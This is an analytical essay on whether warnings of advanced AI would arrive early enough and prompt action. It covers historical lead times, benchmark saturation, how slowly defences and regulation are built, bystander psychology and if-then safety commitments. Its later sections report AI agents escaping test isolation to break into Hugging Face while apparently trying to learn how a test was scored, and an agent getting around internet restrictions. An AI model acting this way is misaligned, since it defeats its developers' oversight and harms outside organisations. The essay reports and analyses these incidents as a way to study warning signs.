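The Wright story is basically true, though its details vary. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* attributes the fifty-year version to a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in 1908. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own account, in which he predicted that people would fly, but not within the brothers' lifetime. These two versions are nearly the same, since Wilbur was 34 when he made the prediction. Orville later remembered him saying "not within a thousand years".

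All three are recollections of a remark he made when discouraged. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. But it had flown 389 feet, and Octave Chanute, an experienced engineer who was there, told them that nobody had ever done better, so the same results could be seen as a failure or a record. Within months, Orville tested small wing surfaces in a wind tunnel made from an old box and found that the published figures for air pressure were probably wrong, which would partly explain the poor lift that had made flight seem a lifetime away.

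The Fermi story is weaker. It comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Around the end of January 1939, Szilard wanted to keep research on chain reactions secret, and Fermi responded "Nuts!" Fermi saw only a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%, that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Isidor Rabi, a colleague, objected that 10% isn't remote if "we may die of it".

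Fermi thought a chain reaction improbable, but he had already raised the possibility himself at a meeting in Washington, and he was soon running an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them on 3 March, about five weeks after the conversation, and Fermi's experiment then found them too. Fermi spent the following months working with Szilard on how to make a chain reaction, so it is misleading to say that he was still confident it was impossible three years before he succeeded.

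Szilard's case supports Yudkowsky's argument better. He took the idea of a chain reaction more seriously than anyone and had been looking for one for years, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application because he couldn't make the process work. In January he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and on 26 January, five weeks after his letter, he sent a telegram cancelling it.

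The physicists still had some time after the neutrons appeared. The first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima six years and five months after Szilard and Zinn's experiment. But they spent much of the early lead time trying to persuade people. A navy committee listened to Fermi and did nothing, and the committee that President Roosevelt appointed was not due to meet until 21 October 1939, more than seven months after the experiment. Szilard's own defence, an agreement among physicists not to publish, had already failed on 18 March, when a French team reported the neutrons in *Nature*.

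### Do experts usually notice late?

Yudkowsky chose these cases because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are surprised. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it was. The important comparison is between how often people say "decades away" when a technology is decades away and how often they say it when the technology is close.

Suppose experts say a technology is far off 95% of the time when it is decades away and 60% of the time when it is less than five years away. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after hearing the experts say this, put the chance of "decades away" at 61%. If experts say it 90% of the time even when the technology is close, she should put the chance at only 51%, so their opinion is almost no evidence. Two anecdotes can't show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

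The 2016 survey of AI researchers is a fairer sample because it fixed its list of milestones in advance. The researchers' forecasts were badly wrong for some milestones, but they weren't too late on average.

### How common are sudden jumps?

A signal would also give little warning if the technology advanced in one large jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress arrive early. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a technology that had been improving by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of ordinary progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

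*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The atomic bomb is the most extreme modern case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. That rate is too high for technology in general because the researchers looked for trends that might contain them. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies and found 12 big jumps. Its author guessed that a third of the 12 would survive closer study, which makes four in 50.

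Even in AI Impacts' sample, the chance of a large jump in a given trend was only about 0.1% a year, or 2% over 20 years. But large jumps accounted for 14% of progress, on average. The 14% figure is more relevant to a field that may make a lot of progress in a few years.

The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks famous for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so steadily that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stood out. But these are only two trends, and neither measured general ability.

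Some jumps were predictable. The Wrights' first aeroplane was about as fast as the best ocean liners of a few years later, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gradually got faster and flew further, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks people following the speed of rockets could likewise have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

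AI may have similar thresholds. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Measuring success on each step would therefore give more warning than measuring only finished tasks, which would show almost no success and then a sudden leap.

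Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of the changes. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect less time before the next milestone than the old trend implies.

### Fourteen months from failure to saturation

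Even smooth progress can leave little time to respond. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch corrected the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Errors affected 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. Even if the same share of Tier 4 was unsolvable at first, the best early model solved only about 9% of the solvable problems.

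Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 62.7% in early September. Both scores used the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Whether the model crossed a threshold of 80% would therefore have depended on which harness the testers chose.

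If the FrontierMath score had followed a smooth S-shaped curve from 5% to 97.6%, it would have passed 20% about 11 months before reaching 97.6%, and 50% about eight months before. A government that used 50% as its tripwire for starting work would have had about eight months until AI could do nearly everything the test measures.

But a model can solve every Tier 4 problem and still be unable to carry out a cyberattack or a takeover. The problems have definite answers, while an attack would require long and messy work against people who resist. The 14 months is not an estimate of how long we have until a catastrophe.

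AI can go from failing almost every task in a benchmark to solving almost all of them in about a year. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities might rise as quickly. Once a benchmark is saturated, it can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one, so people who rely on it lose their warning when they may need it most.

### How long do defences take?

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of how quickly a government can build a defence, because its dates are public. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companies that supply these systems must assess their risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the system.

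The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Member states and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies then had two years to comply with most of the high-risk rules. But the technical standards they needed were late, so an amending law moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the original deadline.

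The EU's main rules for high-risk AI will have taken six years and seven months to go from proposal to application, assuming no further delay. Politicians took three years and three months to decide on them, and putting them into practice takes another three years and four months. If the EU had started only when ChatGPT was released, the same process would have ended in mid-2029.

The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added some after ChatGPT appeared, and those rules began to apply in August 2025, two years and eight months after its release. Although the original proposal had partly missed what needed regulating, amending it was still much quicker than writing a new law would have been.

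Computer defences can take much longer to put in place. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets, and nobody knows when one will exist. In December 2016, the American standards agency NIST asked cryptographers to propose replacements. It published the first three standards in August 2024. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to work out by 2028 which systems they need to replace, upgrade the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035.

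The switch to new encryption methods takes about 19 years, 11 of them after the methods are ready. Better mathematics would barely shorten those 11 years, because organisations have to find and replace every old device. People didn't wait for a working code-breaking machine before starting, partly because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they have one.

Emergencies can speed up the development of defences. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. But researchers had already spent decades on the underlying methods, so the 11 months cover only the last stage of the work.

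| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| *Time after a sign* | |
| ChatGPT to the present, without advanced AI | About 4 years so far |
| Neutrons from uranium to the atomic bomb | 6 years 5 months |
| *Speed of AI progress* | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, 0.5% to 62.7% | Under 6 months |
| *Time to build a defence* | |
| Covid-19 vaccine, after decades of research | 11 months |
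| EU rules for general-purpose AI, after ChatGPT | 2 years 8 months |
| EU high-risk rules, from proposal to application | 6 years 7 months |
| New encryption, from first call to last upgrade | About 19 years |

A four-year warning would have been enough for the vaccine and the general-purpose rules, which both built on earlier work, but not for either defence that started from scratch.

### When does the public see the signal?

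The lead time starts when an AI system first has the ability in question, but outsiders may not find out until much later. Fermi's reactor first worked, in secret, more than two and a half years before Hiroshima. Most people learned about the atomic bomb from the news of the bombing, so they had no lead time.

AI companies also have new models months before their customers do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a milestone gives two years' warning but the public sees it seven months late, 17 months remain. Seven months is also half the time models took to go from solving almost none of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to saturating the benchmark.

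Safety measures can make this gap longer. A company that spends an extra six months testing a dangerous model protects its customers, but the public also learns six months later that such a model exists. Companies could avoid this delay by giving independent testers access to unreleased models and leaving them free to report what they find.

News of a warning shot can also arrive late. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anyone waiting for this kind of incident lost up to three months. Sometimes the company itself is slow to notice. OpenAI took about a week to find that its agents had probably attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face that July.

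A reporting deadline solves only part of this problem. California gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the 15 days start when they discover it. If nobody notices an incident for three months, a developer can meet the deadline and still report it more than three months after it happened.

### Does slow adoption buy time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would object to measuring lead time from when a model gains an ability. They think the serious effects come when people put AI to use, which takes years. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Driverless taxis have also spread slowly and still account for only a tiny share of American driving.

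Several of the jumps that Grace describes support them. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was thousands of years ahead of the trend for short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. It failed after about a month, and nobody had another working transatlantic cable until 1866. The *Great Eastern*, which laid that second cable, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its cargo holds. Printing also spread slowly. After the press arrived, the doubling time for European book production fell from 104 years to 43, according to AI Impacts.

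If AI follows this pattern, a government that sees a model capable of doing most office work may still have years before most offices use it. It could spend that time on retraining, new laws and better security.

The atomic bomb is a counterexample. The United States first tested one on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima 21 days later. Using the bomb didn't require winning customers or redesigning factories, because a single organisation had built it, paid for it and decided to use it.

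Only some of the harms AI could do would require wide adoption. Mass unemployment would require thousands of companies to adopt AI, so slow adoption would give more warning. But a model could help make a biological weapon with only a few users. A developer is also the first user of its own models, so a model could escape the company's computers before any customer uses it. The developer has to finish the security against this before running the model, so the only useful warning for that defence comes from earlier, weaker models.

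## Would people act on the signal?

Even a signal that comes early enough is useless if everyone who sees it waits for somebody else to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people will do this with advanced AI, because they are waiting for a kind of sign that will never come.

Yudkowsky argues that people who suspect a danger hesitate because they would look foolish if it came to nothing, and that they mistake this discomfort for doubt about the evidence. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, so smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out calmly when the alarm rings. The alarm creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone has heard it and everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

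Yudkowsky then argued that no event in AI, short of advanced AI itself, will have the same effect. Sceptics can always say that a task was easier than it looked, as they did with chess and Go. In articles he had read, leading researchers said they would be convinced that advanced AI was near if they could see how to build it with present tools, if their own work stopped feeling difficult, or if an AI seemed truly clever in conversation. But companies pay their best researchers to do difficult things, so the work will always feel hard, and the other two conditions might not be met until advanced AI had practically arrived.

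He therefore expected many warning signs but no clear alarm, with people feeling about as uncertain after each new sign as before it. He had noticed something similar while raising money for his research institute, when people who planned to donate the next year quite often put it off for another year.

Yudkowsky offered a test for anyone who thinks they are only waiting for evidence. A funder might give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years but not feel that this is enough to act on. To take the test, she imagines that everyone else gives it the same chance and thinks it right to start paying for defences. If she would then be happy to pay, she was waiting for other people to agree rather than for evidence. The test is a little unfair because some defences, such as a treaty, need other people to join in. It works better for a research grant, which she could make by herself.

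### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky relied on an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
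| Three ordinary students | At least one student in 38% of groups |

If students in groups of three had behaved like students on their own, the chance that all three would ignore the smoke would have been 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. Only one of the 24 students did so in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

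It is less clear why the groups sat still. Yudkowsky thinks people didn't want to look frightened. Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts points out that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that each student saw the others were calm and concluded nothing was wrong. If embarrassment is the problem, better evidence about AI may not help much, because people who are already convinced will keep quiet. If people are misreading the situation, a few respected researchers who look worried could change a lot of minds.

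Bystanders are often more likely to act outside the laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that people normally intervene in public conflicts. But the evidence about advanced AI is more ambiguous than a fight in the street.

### Do fire alarms even work?

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's argument, but she thinks he overestimates the effect of fire alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. A person alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting among actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some customers had hoped to finish their meals and others had refused to leave. This is weaker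 evidence than the films because the alarm may have rung too late.

Grace doubts that fire alarms, when they do empty a building, work mainly by creating common knowledge. An alarm can wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. It also lets a cautious person cite something other than their own sense of smell as a reason to leave. In a school or university dormitory, people know that somebody in authority will be angry if they stay.

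She also lists dangers that societies took seriously without any single alarm. In the 1970s, a few scientists began to suspect that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea in 1976, and several national bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, also began with a handful of people who disliked particular experiments. Other scientists still opposed them when the field met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions.

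Grace thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Fear of looking silly slows them down but doesn't stop them. She advises anyone who now thinks AI isn't worth acting on to allow for this bias when reading the evidence, but she doesn't think the absence of an alarm is a reason to rush to act.

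The history of ozone protection partly supports both views. Countries started banning CFCs years before the hole over Antarctica was discovered in 1985, so they didn't need a dramatic event to begin. But they didn't agree on a worldwide treaty until 1987, and the hole probably helped. The bombing of Hiroshima was extremely dramatic, yet it didn't settle what everyone should do next. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

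### Common knowledge has to be built

A commenter on Grace's essay accepted that alarms rarely occur naturally and saw this as the problem. The commenter argued that creating common knowledge takes a lot of effort, so where nobody has made that effort, people tend to coordinate only after a disaster, as with Covid, Chernobyl and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. A list of disasters can't show how often gradual concern succeeds, because nobody remembers the accidents it prevented. But none of Grace's examples shows that gradual concern works fast enough for AI, and she admits that it isn't obviously adequate.

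The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Grace points out that people had to create fire alarms too, by deciding how much smoke should set one off and teaching everyone to go outside when they heard it. She adds that a person who writes an evacuation rule long before a fire doesn't look scared, so the rule can be more cautious than anyone in a smoky room would dare to be. This is a good reason to set tripwires while the danger still seems remote.

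Even with perfect common knowledge, people may leave it to others to act. *The Psychologist* describes a game that researchers designed to imitate a bystander's choice. In the game, market traders each earn $1 a day. Occasionally the manager needs help from one of them, and whoever helps loses half a day's earnings. If nobody helps, the manager fines every trader $1.

Suppose the manager asks for help over a loudspeaker, so that everyone knows that everyone has heard. Each trader would still rather somebody else did it. If they are selfish and can't talk to each other, they settle into a pattern where helping and waiting cost the same on average:

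(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) × $1 = $0.50,

where *n* is the number of traders and *p* is the chance that each one helps. The left side is the expected fine for a trader who waits. With two traders, each helps half the time, and nobody helps on 25% of occasions. With five, each helps only 16% of the time, and nobody helps on 42% of occasions.

Five governments could all accept the danger from advanced AI and still fail to act, because each hopes that another will pay for the research. An alarm is much more useful if one of them has already agreed to respond.

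### What would make a warning shot work?

A warning shot might move people more than any test score. In 2026, a group of researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence published eight criteria for one that leads to effective action:

- *Likely.* It has to happen in the first place.
- *Timely.* It comes while people can still prevent the larger danger.
- *Visceral.* It makes a strong impression.
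- *Sudden.* People experience it as a single moment and don't get used to it bit by bit.
- *Unexpected.* It surprises them enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
- *Attribution.* They blame AI for it, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- *Backlash.* It turns them against further AI development.
- *Response availability.* A workable policy is ready, and people in a position to promote it already support it.

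The researchers judged several hypothetical disasters by the first seven, since the eighth depends little on the type of disaster. A pandemic created with AI's help would easily count as visceral and sudden. But scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be even harder than tracing a pandemic's origin. Companies could also say that the world needed better AI to develop treatments.

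The cyberattacks people remember aren't always the most sophisticated. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down and Americans queued to panic-buy petrol, although the attackers had never reached the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it.

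Warnings can also fail when change is gradual. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, which would have sounded like frightening fiction twenty years earlier. The press treated robotic assaults as defence-industry news because each step had been only slightly stranger than the last.

Whether the seventh criterion is necessary depends on what a person wants. If an AI-assisted attack on a water company led a government to pay for better computer security, these researchers would think people had misunderstood its significance, but a funder who already wanted better computer security would welcome the result. The criteria also cannot all be essential for action on every danger, since the 1976 report on ozone was neither sudden nor visceral.

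### People may learn the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are pessimistic about warning shots for another reason. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy attack that people could survive and learn from. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, so people might learn a lesson that applies only to weak systems.

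Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into helping with a biological weapon. An AI company could respond that the real danger is bad people, and that it must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Or it could say that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to notice, so the next one should be smarter. Either response would speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

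Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example is gain-of-function research, which can include making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Biosecurity experts had warned for years before Covid that a virus might escape from a laboratory. Nobody knows whether Covid began that way, but they think the mere possibility should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025, such research continued around the world with few restrictions, and the subject had become more political, though they mention that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding it. Covid also led to vaccines within a year, so people responded much more strongly to the disease than to one of its possible causes.

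They find a more hopeful precedent in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had very little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who were ready could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But this precedent is also worrying, because if the response to a shock depends mainly on who has a plan ready, people with bad plans can use the shock too.

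Sometimes people want to fix a problem but don't know how. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft because they understood every part of it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies have no such understanding of their models. When a model does something alarming, they retrain it until it rarely does so again, but they may not learn why it happened.

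### Alarms that people imagined in 2021

In late 2021, the blogger Peter McCluskey listed 13 scenarios for how an AI fire alarm might or might not happen. He defined a fire alarm as something that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who had written a book about alignment, did at the time. He gave each scenario a probability but admitted that he had made the numbers up. The probabilities add up to more than 100% because the scenarios could overlap.

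| Scenario | Chance of causing an alarm | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20%, plus 15% for a false alarm | Safe Superintelligence had raised $1 billion by 2024 with almost no product |
| AI companies spend $100 billion a year on computing | 20%, plus 10% for a false alarm | Amazon and Alphabet each planned capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026 |
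| Recognised experts reach a consensus by the late 2020s | 15% | Experts still disagreed by decades about dates |
| AI systems cheat, manipulate or disobey the people they work for | 30%, plus 30% for publicity without a clear alarm | Several widely reported incidents |

Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported the two spending plans in July 2026. Not all of that money is for AI, but the totals are so large that McCluskey's threshold has very probably been crossed. Researchers who expect advanced AI around 2050 presumably don't all sound more worried than an author of a book on its dangers, so his 90% standard probably hasn't been met. Spending grew every year, but no single year's budget seemed alarming.

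His fourth scenario, to which he gave a 30% chance, was the best guess. Incidents would get a lot of publicity without causing a clear alarm, which is a fair description of the summer of 2026. He gave a 15% chance to another scenario that also looks familiar, in which AI would overtake people in one field after another and there would be "massive confusion" about whether to worry.

A commenter who checked the list in 2024 thought the strongest response so far had come in spring 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google and warned about the technology, and industry leaders signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Neither was a technical breakthrough, which fits Grace's suggestion that a famous scientist's change of mind works more like a fire alarm than a victory at Go does, because someone else has taken responsibility for judging the danger.

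### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and was supposed to have isolated them. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an article in the Oman Observer, reports that the agents took more than 17,000 actions on their own before Hugging Face contained them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

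METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. This explanation is more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares might have expected, but it is still far less precise than identifying which part of a spacecraft caught fire.

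By the eight criteria, this was a mixed warning. It was sudden, and few people outside the field would have expected it. It couldn't be blamed on nature or a foreign government, because OpenAI itself identified the attackers. But it wasn't visceral, because nobody died or had to queue for petrol. In the article, the head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025 thinks people find such incidents easy to dismiss because they cause no serious harm.

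OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 45 days after it identified its agents as the probable attackers.

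On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. This time OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

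The second response was stronger than the first, much as Grace's gradual model would predict. It was also necessary because the first hadn't solved the problem, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument that an organisation careless enough to need a shock usually stays careless after it.

### Words, pauses and rules

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

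Governments were divided. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. Axios reported that by 14 September President Trump had rejected AI guardrails and said that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it's voluntary and no court can enforce it. In early October, he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

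| Kind of response | Examples | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Amodei's essay, Altman's and Musk's support | Nothing |
| Company pauses | OpenAI in August and September, Anthropic in August | Nothing, since each company decides when to resume |
| Voluntary commitments | Outside evaluators, the White House accord | Nothing that a court can enforce |
| Government inquiries | Hawley's investigation | Possibly to answer questions, but not to change how companies build AI |

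The pauses count for more than the statements, because a company that delays a product loses money. But nothing in the table requires anyone to spend money on defences or gives a regulator the power to stop a training run. Some other measures from the same months only look like responses. For example, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

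Yudkowsky's 2017 predictions look half right. He said that no sign would persuade everyone, and none has. But he also expected the heads of major AI laboratories to mock such worries until almost the end. Several of them now say publicly that their industry should be more careful, and few people would be embarrassed to agree with them. Yudkowsky might answer that he expected people to speak up only when little time was left, and that we may have reached that point. Nobody can rule that out yet. Still, fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation for why powerful people said they were worried in September 2026 and then signed something unenforceable. Their behaviour fits the traders' game better, where everyone has heard the same public warning and hopes somebody else will pay.

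In the Oman Observer article, the former head of CISA proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet every week to examine incidents and near misses and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is. The council would give its assessment to one senior White House official, who would be responsible for responding and could order more testing or start an emergency response. She says this needs no new agency or law.

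Her evidence is a list of disasters that came after warnings, including the 2001 attacks, Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. She admits that not every warning justifies drastic action, but her list leaves out warnings that came to nothing. A council that produced 52 frightening stories a year would raise many false alarms, and the official might learn to ignore them. This arrangement would still be better than having nobody whose job is to decide.

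### An alarm can start a race

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew that the Soviets had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August, but this hadn't worried them much. An American admiral called the satellite "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but it frightened the public. Within a year, Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled from its level before the launch.

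Sputnik worked very well as a fire alarm. People suddenly took known facts seriously, and everyone knew that everyone else had seen them. The US government spent money within months, but it used the money to speed up its own programmes.

An alarm about AI could have the same effect because the evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up its own AI programme. On a simple view, it does so if

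*a* × *V* > *r* × *L*,

where *a* is how much speeding up raises its chance of being first, *V* is the value of being first, *r* is the extra risk of catastrophe from hurrying, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. With *a* at 20%, *V* at 100 units, *r* at 1% and *L* at 1,000 units, the government compares 20 with 10 and speeds up. An incident that raises *r* to 3% makes the comparison 20 against 30, and the government should slow down. But if the same incident convinces it that being first is worth 200 units, it compares 40 with 30 and speeds up after all.

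The response to the Hugging Face attack was mixed. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But after he met President Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The attack may have been a relatively good kind of alarm because it showed a company losing control of its own agents, whereas Sputnik showed that a rival was ahead. A Chinese model that suddenly beat every American one would be much more like Sputnik. McCluskey wrote that he would rather have no alarm than one that convinced generals to race.

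Investors and armies most want better AI when it has just reached an impressive milestone. If people wait for that milestone before committing money to defences, the money will have to compete with what investors and armies are spending on AI.

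## Have thresholds set in advance been kept?

People can act on a warning faster if they have already written down how they will respond. In late 2023, AI companies began setting thresholds and responses in advance. Some of their models have since reached the thresholds, so we can check what the companies did.

### A complete if-then commitment

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The example is a model that could replace a human expert in advising someone on making a chemical or biological weapon.

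The imagined attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

In the ideal test, some novices would try to make the weapon with the model's help and others would try without it, but testers obviously can't do this. They could use a harmless organism that presents similar laboratory problems, but that is still slow and expensive. Most tests are therefore much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer exam questions about biology probably can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but if it answers them all, testers still don't know whether it could.

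A model over the threshold needs two safeguards. First, the company may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attacker from getting the dangerous advice. A team of testers checks this by trying to get the advice, and the company passes only if they fail. Second, the company must store the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing.

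If either safeguard is missing, the company must not release or even keep the model. In practice, the company would probably have to pause development once tests showed that the threshold was near.

People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can accept this commitment. Someone who thinks such a model is 30 years away expects to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment also gives a company a deadline for building its safeguards.

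When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025. The frameworks varied in completeness. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but planned to decide case by case which safeguards each capability required.

### "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, with severe harm meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI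 must have strong safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical in any category until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

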